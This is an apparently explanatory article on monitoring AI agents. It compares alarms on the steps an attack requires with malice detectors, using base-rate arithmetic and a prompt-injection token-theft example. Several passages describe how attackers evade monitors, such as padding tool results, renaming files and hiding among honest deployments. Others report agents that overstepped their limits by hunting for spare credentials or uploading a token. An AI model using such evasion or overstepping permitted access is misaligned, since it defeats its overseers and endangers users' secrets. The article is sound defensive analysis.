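# Monitoring AI agents: alarms on the steps an attack requires versus detectors of malice

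## What the two kinds of monitor look for

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a shell, a web browser or an e-mail client. Agents can write and run code, manage files and work across several applications. They get less human oversight than chatbots, and Anthropic noted in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that this leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wants. Companies that run agents therefore often add a monitor, which is any rule, classifier or model that reads an agent's actions and raises an alarm or blocks an action.

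A precondition signal is an alarm that fires whenever the monitor observes a step that every attack of a given kind must include, such as reading a password. A malice detector, now usually a language model, judges whether an action is harmful or against the user's wishes. A precondition signal misses few attacks, but honest work often includes the same steps, so when attacks are rare nearly all of its alarms are false. A malice detector can be far more selective, but then it misses attacks that resemble ordinary work.

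### Agents, sessions and monitors

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* follows Russell and Norvig's AI textbook in defining an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A language model acts through tools. In a tool call, the model writes a tool's name and some arguments, and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. A coding agent fixing a failing test might call one tool to open a file, another to edit it and a third to run the tests, reading each result before choosing the next step.

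A session is the full record of one agent run, consisting of the user's request, the tool calls and their results. OpenAI's developer documentation splits a session into turns, each of which can hold several model responses and tool calls. A follow-up message from the user starts a new turn. Anthropic calls the record a "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory" and includes the model's reasoning in it. Designers choose whether to show a monitor that reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that covertly pursue goals of their own, leaves it out. It defines a monitor as a language model and a prompt that together take the user's queries, the tool calls and the tool outputs and produce a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Other monitors score each step separately. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes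 a family of them whose input is a sequence of triples (tool name, arguments, result). For either kind, someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, and a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent work.

### A stolen credential

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to deploy a web application to the company's cloud account. A file on the machine holds an access token, a string of characters that lets whoever has it act on that account. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the documentation of a software package, telling any agent that reads it to post the token to a server the attacker controls. The agent reads the documentation and complies. Two things have to happen for this theft to succeed:

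1. The agent obtains the token, by opening the file or by running some command that prints it.
2. The token leaves the machine over an outbound channel, such as a web request, an e-mail or a push to a remote code repository.

Given the same request without the hidden instruction, the agent still opens the file, because the cloud provider will not accept a deployment without the token. It then sends the token over the network to the provider to log in. An alarm on "token read, then data sent out" therefore fires on both the theft and the deployment.

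The two sessions differ in their destination. The provider issued the token and needs to see it, whereas the attacker's server has nothing to do with the task. The automatic approval system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes a similar distinction. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, "standard credential flows" are among the exceptions for cases where a blocking rule technically matches but the action is benign, while a request that posts the machine's environment variables to an outside address goes against the user's intent no matter what prompted it.

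A condition is necessary for a kind of attack if every attack of that kind includes it, even if benign work includes it too. It is sufficient if its presence guarantees that an attack is under way. Reading the token is necessary for stealing it but far from sufficient. Sending the token to an address unrelated to the task is close to sufficient, though the user might have mistyped the address or be running a security drill. It is not necessary in any form that a monitor can easily check, because an attacker could rent storage from the same cloud provider and have the token delivered there, which would make the destination look like part of the deployment.

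A condition is necessary only for attacks of a stated kind. If an agent keeps notes between runs, it could read the token on Monday and send it on Tuesday, so "read and sent within one session" holds only for thefts that begin and end in one session. An alarm can also miss some of the ways an agent could meet the condition. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) gives the example of an intruder who can create a scheduled task on a Windows machine with PowerShell, a direct Registry edit, a command-line program or an XML file. If a team's rules detect two out of eight known ways of carrying out a technique, Feffer calls this 2/8 implementation coverage. Similarly, a rule that detects only the opening of the credentials file will miss an agent that reads the token by printing an environment variable.

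A malice detector starts from the task instead. In *Back to Basics* (2026), the instructions to one such detector tell it to consider whether the agent's actions bear directly on the main task and whether any are "unnecessary or out of scope", and then to give a score from 0 to 100. They also caution that "Sometimes benign actions look suspicious." Scope here means authorisation scope, the actions and targets that the user has permitted for the task. Users rarely write these down, so the detector has to infer them from a request like "deploy the app", which is much of what makes its job difficult.

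### Signatures, anomalies and specifications

The ways computer security sorts detectors don't map onto the distinction between precondition signals and malice detectors.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) defines a signature as a pattern that corresponds to a known threat, such as an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe". An attacker can get past that signature by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". Anomaly detection compares activity with a profile of what is normal. A large file transfer that maintenance staff run once a month can set it off if the profile was built in a quieter week. Specification-based detection reports every departure from a written statement of what a program should do. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) applies it to programs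 that run with special rights. *On Preventing Intrusions by Process Behavior Monitoring* (Sekar, Bowen and Segal, 1999) gives the example of fingerd, a Unix service that answers queries about users and needs to launch exactly one other program. The paper's rule shuts fingerd down if it tries to launch anything else.

A signature may describe a step that every attacker must take, or only a detail such as a file name. An anomaly may be harmless, such as a company's first deployment by an agent, while a theft during the fiftieth deployment may not register as an anomaly at all. Specifications come closer to authorisation scope, but a coding agent gets a new job with every request, unlike a program such as fingerd, which always does the same one. An attack can also stay within the specification, for example by sending the token to the attacker's storage at the approved cloud provider.

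Many rules for "suspicious patterns" describe something neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by the non-profit MITRE, analyses one rule that fires when someone runs AdFind, a tool for listing the users and computers on a Windows network, with certain arguments and under the file name adfind.exe. The pattern is not necessary, because an intruder can rename the file, and not sufficient, because administrators run AdFind too, as noted in the rule's own entry. The Center ranks rules highest when they rest on "invariant behaviors", which are necessary conditions because no implementation of a technique can avoid them.

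A signal that every attack must produce is still of little use if harmless programs produce it too. Sekar and colleagues observed that, except in some denial-of-service attacks, any damage to a computer happens through system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. An alarm on every system call would therefore miss almost no attacks, but it would also fire on every program anyone runs. Sekar and colleagues instead filtered particular calls with particular arguments. Feffer separates two properties, which a signal can have in very different degrees: robustness, or how hard the signal is for an attacker to evade, and precision, or how well it tells malicious activity from benign.

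Reading a token is an ambiguous technique, which Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, define as one whose observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. Their example is looking up a machine's network settings, which intruders and technicians both do. They recommend adding context, such as who acted, with what commands, when and where, and what happened before and after. The logs have to contain that context, and Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, make it a minimum requirement that a log source contain whatever is needed to tell malicious activity from benign. For the stolen token, a log that recorded only that a connection opened, without its destination, would not meet that requirement.

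Adding context to a precondition signal, however, weakens its guarantee. If the alarm on the token also requires that the destination is not on the approved list, most of the false alarms disappear, but the combined condition is no longer necessary for a theft, because a theft can go through an approved destination. As designers add context, the signal gradually becomes more like a malice detector.

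### Four ways an agent goes wrong

The word "attack" suggests an enemy, and often there is none. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

In prompt injection, described above, planted text in a file, a web page or a tool's output redirects the agent to the attacker's ends. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent ran into an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens it could use. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. A user told one agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job on the cluster with the most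 similar name, which could have been someone else's. The remaining threat is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it evaluates each model for it before release.

These threats have different necessary conditions. Theft by an outsider requires the token to reach the outsider. The agent that hunts for spare tokens and uses one on the company's own systems sends nothing to a stranger, so an alarm on traffic to unknown addresses would not go off, even though the user never permitted what the agent did. The mistaken deletion involves no secret, and the only step it requires is a delete command, which agents issue routinely. "Malice detector" is a slightly misleading name, since overeager and mistaken agents bear no malice; the detector judges whether an action is harmful or unwanted.

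A misaligned model may plan with the monitor in mind. It can rename files, encode its commands and choose a plausible destination, which makes it harder to catch with a malice detector or pattern rules. However, it must still obtain a token before it can send it.

### Counting alarms

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 10,000 agent sessions, and the agent steals a token in 10 of them. Two monitors watch every session.

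| | Thefts, alarm | Thefts, no alarm | Benign, alarm | Benign, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition signal (token read, data sent out) | 10 | 0 | 1,998 | 7,992 |
| Malice detector | 8 | 2 | 20 | 9,970 |

The base rate, π, is the share of sessions that are attacks, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Recall, r, is the share of attacks on which the monitor fires. It is 100% for the precondition signal and 80% for the malice detector, which therefore has a miss rate (1 − r) of 20%. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of benign sessions on which the monitor fires. It is 20% for the precondition signal and 0.2% for the malice detector. For the precondition signal, f equals the benign frequency of the condition, q, which is the share of benign sessions in which the agent reads a token and sends data out. This share depends on what people use their agents for.

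Precision is the share of alarms that are true. Axelsson (2000) calls it the Bayesian detection rate in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The precondition signal raised 2,008 alarms, of which 10 were thefts, so its precision was about 0.5%. The malice detector raised 28 alarms, of which 8 were thefts, so its precision was about 29%. Most of the malice detector's alarms were false even though it flagged only about two benign sessions in a thousand. The likelihood ratio, r divided by f, is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that an attack is under way. It is 5 for the precondition signal and about 400 for the malice detector.

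All of these figures depend on whether the unit is a session or an action. If each session contains fifty tool calls and a theft takes two of them, the base rate per action is 20 in 500,000, twenty-five times lower than the rate per session. Anthropic reports the error rates of its approval system per action, so they are not directly comparable with rates per session.

They also depend on which benign sessions are in the test set. If no honest agent in the set touches a credential, the precondition signal will have a false-positive rate near zero, but that figure will be useless. Researchers therefore use hard negatives, which are benign sessions chosen or built to look like attacks, such as the ordinary deployment with its token.

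### What an alarm sets off

How much disruption a false alarm causes depends on the response to it. The least disruptive response is to log the event for later. Nobody loses time over 1,998 extra log entries, but logging an event doesn't stop a theft. Scarfone and Mell's guide uses this difference to separate intrusion detection, which records and notifies, from intrusion prevention, which also tries to stop the attack.

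A monitor can block by ending the whole session or by refusing a single action. Claude Code refuses the action and tells the agent to look for a safer path. It stops the agent and turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, so after a false alarm the agent usually just has to retry once. A monitor can also ask the user for permission before the action runs, which protects the token if the user reads the question.

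The alarm can also go to a human reviewer other than the user, as it does for OpenAI's internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity, and alerts staff who can investigate. This is too late to prevent the theft of a token, but the company can still cancel the token.

The last option is to send the case to a second model. In this design, called a staged monitor, a quick first check looks at everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a slower, more careful one. The first check can raise many false alarms, but there is a limit. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* warns that a high false-positive rate would overwhelm the more resource-intensive oversight that follows. With the invented counts above, the precondition signal would send about one session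 in five to the second model.

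## The arithmetic of rare attacks and necessary conditions

The precision figures in the example, about 0.5% for the precondition signal and 29% for the malice detector, came from counting sessions. The same count works for any number of sessions, N. A monitor raises πrN true alarms on the attacks and (1 − π)fN false alarms on the benign sessions. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels:

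precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' formula applied to alarms. It is often easier to use with odds, meaning the number of attacks for each benign session:

odds of an attack after an alarm = π / (1 − π) × r / f

The first factor is the odds of an attack before the monitor runs, and the second is the likelihood ratio. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, those odds are 1/9,999, so the likelihood ratio must be 9,999 for an alarm to be as likely true as false. Raising recall from 50% to 100% only doubles the likelihood ratio, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.001% multiplies it by a thousand.

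Most people have poor intuition about base rates. Axelsson gives the example of a test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people with a wrong result outnumber sick people with a right one by about a hundred to one. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that in 1955 Meehl and Rosen noticed fellow psychologists mistaking the probability of a sign given a diagnosis for the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. Necessary conditions make this mistake especially tempting, because "every thief reads the token" sounds like a reason to suspect anyone who reads the token.

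### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of Unix workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, a figure he based on an earlier study of the traces intruders leave. Twenty records in a million then belong to an intrusion, so π = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Give this site a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Its precision is

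2 × 10⁻⁵ / (2 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.99998 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.67

or 66% as Axelsson rounds it. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision is still 58%. Missing three intrusions in ten costs only eight points or so. Letting the false-positive rate rise to 1 in 1,000, on the other hand, brings precision down to about 2% even if the detector misses nothing.

Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day, which one security officer might just manage to look at. He thinks low precision would "teach" the officer to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate them all. He has no experiments on security staff to support this and relies on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. He takes these to show that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are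 false. He also repeats old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

The two intrusions a day were a guess, as Axelsson acknowledged, and so was the volume of records. The required false-positive rate depends on both. But his conclusion that false alarms are the limiting factor holds for any plausible values, since it would fail only if intrusions made up a large share of all activity.

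In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) warned designers against any rule with "even a remote chance of triggering in the face of benign activity". Taken literally, this forbids nearly every precondition signal, because honest work includes nearly all the steps of an attack. The advice is good for an alarm that summons a person, but much too strict for one that only selects sessions for another check.

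### The likelihood ratio of a necessary condition

An alarm on a necessary condition has recall r = 1, and its false-positive rate f is the benign frequency q. The formula becomes

precision = π / (π + (1 − π)q)

and the likelihood ratio is 1/q. A step that occurs in 30% of benign sessions multiplies the odds of an attack by 3.3. No engineering work on the alarm can improve on that, because q depends on what honest agents do all day. Precision reaches 50% only if q ≤ π / (1 − π), which means that the benign sessions containing the step must not outnumber the attacks.

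For some illustrative values of q and π, precision comes to:

| Benign frequency q | π = 1 in 100 | π = 1 in 1,000 | π = 1 in 10,000 | π = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 0.33% | 0.033% | 0.0033% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 0.99% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |

When the step's rate in honest work, q, is 0.3 and the attack rate, π, is 1 in 10,000, about one alarm in 3,000 is for a real attack. As long as attacks are much rarer than the step, precision is roughly π/q, so choosing a step that is ten times rarer in honest work raises precision about as much as a tenfold increase in attacks would.

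Low values of q are rare for the things agents do on a computer. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* compared system-call traces from benign and malicious sessions in a collection of 4,047. On the features that best separated the two groups, the median benign session matched the median malicious one, and the groups differed only in roughly the top tenth of values. An alarm set low enough to catch half the attacks on such a feature would therefore fire on about half the benign sessions, for a likelihood ratio of 1. The overlap is partly by design, since the benign tasks required agents to start programs, search the file system and sometimes contact outside servers, but ordinary coding work requires those things too.

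The value of q also depends on which sessions are counted. In the company with the stolen token, q is close to 1 for deployments and close to 0 for sessions in which an agent only corrects the spelling in a manual, so a token read is a far stronger sign of an attack in a spelling session than in a deployment. The company can use this difference without losing any recall if it keeps the alarm on in every session and responds more forcefully where token reads are rare. An attacker who knows about this policy will prefer to hijack deployments.

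The same formula applies to malice detectors. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a simple statistical classifier on the tools that agents called and on features such as the length of the results. Its AUROC was 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen benign session 87.9% of the time. At its working threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of benign sessions. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 4, the same as that of a necessary condition with q = 0.25. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%.

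A language model did only slightly better under the same treatment. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a released prompt that asks a model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Using Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of benign ones from the AgentDojo benchmark. At a 2% attack rate, that gives a precision of 9.6%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of hidden intentions in other models' output and found that precision collapsed when the share of real cases fell to 5%.

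A malice detector's false-positive rate can improve, unlike a precondition signal's. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical actions before an agent carries them out, calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has at least 70% precision at a base rate of 8%. A malice detector that missed 25% of cases would need a false-positive rate of at most about 2.8%, which is demanding but conceivable. A precondition signal would need q, the share of benign sessions that contain the step, to be below about 3.7%. The 8% is a rate of malicious user queries, used as a stand-in for the unknown rate of bad behaviour by agents. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a precondition signal would reach 70% precision only if fewer than about one in 23,000 benign sessions contained the step.

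### What the absence of an alarm is worth

If the agent never obtained the token, it did not steal the token. The probability that a session without an alarm is an attack is

π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

and with r = 1 this is zero, whatever the values of π and q.

When attacks are rare, a session that raises no alarm is unlikely to be an attack under any monitor, so reducing that probability to zero may look less impressive than it is. Axelsson pointed out that this probability gives no cause for concern at any recall. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is an attack, 99.99% of the sessions a monitor passes are benign even if it never fires. A better measure is the number of attacks discarded with the benign sessions. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them attacks, and 30% of the benign sessions contain the step that every attack requires (q = 0.3). Discarding every session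 without that step removes 699,930 sessions and no attacks, whereas discarding the same number at random would lose about 70 attacks. The remaining 300,070 sessions contain all 100 attacks, which raises the attack rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes the same asymmetry in tests for a rare disease, where one negative result nearly rules the disease out but one positive result is almost uninformative. Doctors can solve this by repeating the test if its errors are independent each time. Repetition doesn't help with a precondition signal, because searching the same log again for the same token read will give the same result. Any further evidence has to come from checking something else.

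### Requiring several conditions at once

Stealing the token requires both a read and an outbound transfer. If two conditions are each necessary for an attack, every attack meets both, so an alarm that fires when both are met still has a recall of 1.

Requiring two ordinary detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, analyzed two independent detectors when staff respond only if both fire. The false-positive rates multiply, but so do the recalls, so two detectors that catch 72% and 52% of intrusions catch only 37% together. Requiring several necessary conditions together also reduces false alarms, but it misses no additional attacks, because every attack must meet all of them.

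The size of the reduction depends on how often the steps occur together in honest work. For conditions A and B,

q(A and B) = q(A) × q(B) + cov(A, B)

where the covariance, taken over benign sessions, is positive if sessions with one step tend to include the other. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for paratuberculosis in sheep, makes the same correction when it combines a blood test with a faecal one. In the hypothetical company, suppose that 25% of benign sessions read the token and 50% send data out. If the steps were independent, 12.5% of sessions would include both. The example had 20%, because an agent usually reads a token in order to send something somewhere. The joint frequency could have been as high as 25%, the smaller of the two, and then the second condition would have removed no false alarms at all.

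An alarm on a pair of steps works best when an attack requires both and honest agents never combine them, even if each is common alone. In some companies, reading payroll records and posting to a public web page might come close to being such a pair. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* considers the same extreme for medical tests, where two results always disagree, so a rule that requires two positives never gives a false alarm.

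Correlation quickly limits how much adding more conditions helps. Eight independent necessary conditions, each with q = 0.3, occur together in fewer than 1 in 10,000 benign sessions, which is enough for 50% precision at that base rate. But if each condition after the first turns up in 80% of the benign sessions that met all the earlier ones, getting below 1 in 10,000 takes 37 conditions, and few attacks have 37 steps that nobody can skip. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on each other. A company that runs agents doesn't need to assume independence, because it has plenty of benign sessions and can count how many contain all the steps.

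### Attacks with more than one route

The token in the example sits in a file, but an agent might also find it in an environment variable or an old log. The necessary condition for a theft is then that at least one of the three reads occurs, and its benign frequency is the share of honest sessions with any of the three. If honest sessions include them independently at rates of 10%, 15% and 10%, that share is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 31%. Correlation now helps the defender, because the share could be as low as 15% if the same sessions account for all three reads.

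Leaving a route out of the alarm lowers q but also lowers recall by the share of attacks that take that route. For overeager agents, which aren't trying to evade anything, a company could estimate that share from past incidents and decide that covering a rare route isn't worth the false alarms. But an attacker who learns which route has no alarm will use it every time.

The same thing happens when one alarm has to cover several kinds of harm. Suppose that thefts and malicious deletions each occur in 1 session in 10,000, and that honest agents carry out the steps of a theft in 20% of sessions and delete something in 60%. An alarm for thefts alone is correct about once in every 2,000 times it fires. If the steps are independent, an alarm for either fires in 68% of benign sessions and is correct only about once in every 3,400 times, even though there are twice as many attacks to find. Separate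 alarms are better because a company can respond to each one differently.

With two malice detectors, the base rate of attacks determines whether to respond when either one fires or only when both do. Ulvila and Gaffney considered two identical but independent detectors at a site where a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. If fewer than about 2.5 attempts in a million are intrusions, the cheapest policy that uses the detectors is to respond only when both fire. At higher base rates, it is cheaper to respond when either fires.

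### A first stage that only clears cases

A staged monitor can run the precondition signal first and pass the sessions that trigger it to a slower check. Doctors screen for HIV in this way, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains in arguing for the same approach to neglected tropical diseases. A highly sensitive test comes first, to catch everyone who might be infected, and only the people who test positive get a second one, which can be more expensive and is rarely wrong about healthy people. The recalls of the two stages multiply, and so do the false-positive rates:

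r = r₁ × r₂ and f = f₁ × f₂

Here r₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on the sessions that reach it.

In this arrangement, the first stage can dismiss a session as benign but cannot label it an attack. If it misses 5% of attacks, the second stage never sees them, so the monitor's recall cannot exceed 95%. If it flags 30% of benign sessions, the only harm is that the second stage has more to review. A precondition signal suits the first stage because nearly all of its errors are false alarms.

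The effect of staging on precision depends on which benign sessions raise the false alarms. In the example, the malice detector raised 8 true alarms and 20 false ones, and a fifth of the benign sessions triggered the precondition signal. Suppose the precondition signal runs first. If the 20 false alarms were spread evenly over the benign sessions, only about 4 would remain, and precision would rise from 29% to 67%. If they all came from sessions that read the token and sent data out, all 20 would remain, and precision would stay at 29%. The only benefit of staging would then be that the company runs the detector on 7,992 fewer sessions.

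The second possibility is probably closer to the truth, because a theft detector makes most of its mistakes on work that looks like theft. Abbasi and colleagues' classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% against ordinary sessions alone and 3.9% against hard negatives alone. A second stage behind a precondition signal receives almost nothing but hard negatives, so its developers should measure f₂ on them.

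The saving can still be worth a lot, since a company can spend it on a better second stage. With q = 0.2, the same budget pays for a check five times as expensive per session. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that announce success on tasks they have failed, gives some evidence that cheap first checks make good use of a fixed budget. Simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language-model judge for the same amount of human review, at 3,300 times lower latency. But the classifiers were trained on examples of false success, which is common and made up 45–48% of failures in some settings. Attacks are likely to be rare, and classifiers are unlikely to have examples of them to learn from.

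### False alarms over a long session

Some monitors check every action. If each benign action has a probability f of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, a benign session with n actions has at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Real sessions can be long. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. The median session had 25 tool calls and the mean was 101. One session in ten had 176 or more, and one in a hundred had 1,438 or more. For illustrative values of f, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

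| False-positive rate per action | 25 actions | 176 actions | 1,438 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 16% | 76% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 13% |

The malice detector in the example had a false-positive rate of 0.2% per session. A monitor that checks every action would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 12,500 per action to match that in a median session, and about 1 in 700,000 in a session with 1,438 actions.

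The formula assumes independence, which rarely holds. False alarms cluster because whatever made one action look suspicious usually applies to the next. For example, an agent that deploys an application may use the token thirty times, while an agent that edits a manual never uses it. With a 1% false alarm rate per action and 25 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session is 22% if the actions are independent and only 1% if they always trigger alarms together. It can never exceed 25%, the sum of the individual chances. At the same rate per action, clustering means that fewer sessions are interrupted, but the people in those sessions get false alarms in bursts.

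Recall can accumulate too, if an attack gives the monitor several chances to catch it. But thefts are short, and the honest part of a session may be very long. Axelsson faced a version of this problem when he had to decide how much data a detector may examine before it counts as having missed an intrusion. He set the unit at ten records and thought different attacks would need different units.

One remedy is to set the threshold for the whole session. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for checking agents while they work, records the highest score at any step in each of a set of successful runs, then sets the alarm threshold from a cautious estimate of the top end of those scores. This limits the false alarm rate over an entire run of any length, without requiring the steps to be independent. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% per session, a developer needs about 3,000 benign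 sessions, even with the threshold above every score in them. The method also cannot reduce false alarms from a precondition signal, which has no threshold to raise because the agent either read the token or did not.

### Two tests of whether an alarm is usable

An alarm with low precision can still be usable, depending on the response it triggers. An alarm is unusable for a given response if it fails either of two tests.

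1. **Capacity.** The number of alarms, N × (πr + (1 − π)f), must not exceed the number that the people or machines responding can handle.
2. **Cost.** Precision multiplied by the loss that the response averts must be at least the cost of the response.

The cost test is a standard rule in medicine. *Decision curve analysis revisited* states it for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. The doctor should treat if p times the benefit of treating a sick patient exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of treating a healthy one. Security staff face the same choice for each alarm, with precision in place of p.

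Ulvila and Gaffney apply this reasoning to intrusion detection. Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if the ratio of the cost of ignoring an intrusion to the cost of responding to a false alarm exceeds the number of false alarms for each true one. With a ratio of 500 and a detector with false-positive rates between 2 and 15 in 100,000, responding was worthwhile at any base rate above 6.7 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 15 million. With the same ratio and a precondition signal at q = 0.3, responding is worthwhile only if at least 1 session in about 1,700 is an attack.

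Their detector also stops being useful when more than 0.71% of attempts are intrusions. It misses so many that the cheapest policy is then to treat every attempt as an intrusion, with or without an alarm. A precondition signal has no such limit, because a session without the necessary step is never an attack. Ulvila and Gaffney also use the base rate from a 1998 test of intrusion detectors (43 intrusions in 660,000 network sessions) and find that staff should respond to the detector's alarms. By Bayes' formula, about three in four of those alarms would be false.

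Suppose now that a successful theft costs $10,000 and that 1 session in 10,000 is a theft. All the figures here are illustrative. The value of a response is the precision times the part of the $10,000 that it saves:

| Response to each alarm | Cost | Share of loss averted | Value at q = 0.3 | Value at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model reads the session before the data leaves | $0.05 | 80% | $2.67 | $79 |
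| The monitor refuses the action and the agent tries another way | $0.50 | 50% | $1.67 | $50 |
| An analyst reviews the session afterwards and cancels the token | $10 | 50% | $1.67 | $50 |
| The monitor ends the session | $20 | 100% | $3.33 | $99 |

At q = 0.3, only the first two of the four responses pass the cost test. At q = 0.01, all four pass. A company would also have to add the cost of the second model's false alarms, which the first row leaves out.

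Capacity matters most for the analyst. If the company runs 10,000 sessions a day, q = 0.3 produces about 3,000 alarms a day, which would take 500 hours to review at ten minutes each. At q = 0.01, about 100 alarms would take 17 hours, enough work for two or three people, who would find one theft a day on average. An attacker can also deliberately use up the analysts' time by causing many harmless sessions that trigger the alarm. Axelsson's point about operators applies even when there are enough hours, because an analyst who has just dismissed ninety-nine alarms may not read the hundredth properly.

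If the loss were $1 billion, each alarm at q = 0.3 would be worth more than $300,000 if the response averted the whole loss, and almost any response would pass the cost test. Capacity would then depend largely on how many analysts the company was willing to hire. This is the strongest argument for tolerating very low precision, but it relies on estimates of the loss and the base rate, which are both hard to make. Anyone who overestimates the base rate a hundredfold will overestimate the value of each alarm by about as much.

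Ulvila and Gaffney also count slower service for users during an investigation as a cost of a false alarm, and they note that the total depends on whether staff filter traffic, isolate a machine or disconnect it. Staff can also delay their response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that wait for some time after a signal before acting. In its simulations, a simple policy of this kind performed better than several common ones, including policies that act after a fixed number of signals. Waiting lets more evidence come in, which helps against an intruder who stays for days. But an agent can post a token within seconds of reading it, so a delay protects the token only if the monitor holds back the outbound request in the meantime.

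### Whether an attacker can avoid the alarm

An attacker who knows exactly how a precondition alarm works still cannot skip a step that the attack requires. Precision does not measure this advantage. A malice detector's recall, by contrast, is an average over the attacks its developers tested, and an attacker can choose a different one.

Abbasi and colleagues showed how far recall can fall when an attacker controls something that the detector relies on. Their classifiers had learned that tool results tend to be shorter in attacked sessions. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the result that carried the attacker's planted instruction, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for one classifier and from 68.2% to zero for another. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still have fooled an agent. These were also small trained classifiers, which rely on cruder cues than a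 language model that reads the whole session. Still, padding a web page with text is easy, and an attacker who does so still has to obtain the token.

The guarantee covers only recall. An attacker who has to read the token can do so during a deployment, when every honest agent reads it too. The attacker's read triggers an alarm, but so do thousands of honest reads. If there are too many alarms to respond to, the attacker has no reason to avoid triggering one.

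The guarantee also depends on the defender being right about what the attack requires. Suppose the company's agents run on a machine where the cloud provider's command-line tool is already logged in. An attacker can have an agent use that tool to copy the customer data stored in the account. The agent never opens the credentials file, so an alarm on the token does not go off, even though this theft may be worse than the one the alarm was meant to catch.

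Testing cannot establish that a step is necessary. Even if all 20 known attacks included the step, as many as 14% of all attacks could still avoid it, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, but attackers who look for a way around the alarm will deliberately act differently. A better argument is based on how the system works. If the provider's servers reject every request that lacks a valid token, then anyone who makes requests from outside needs one, whether or not the defender has ever seen an attack.

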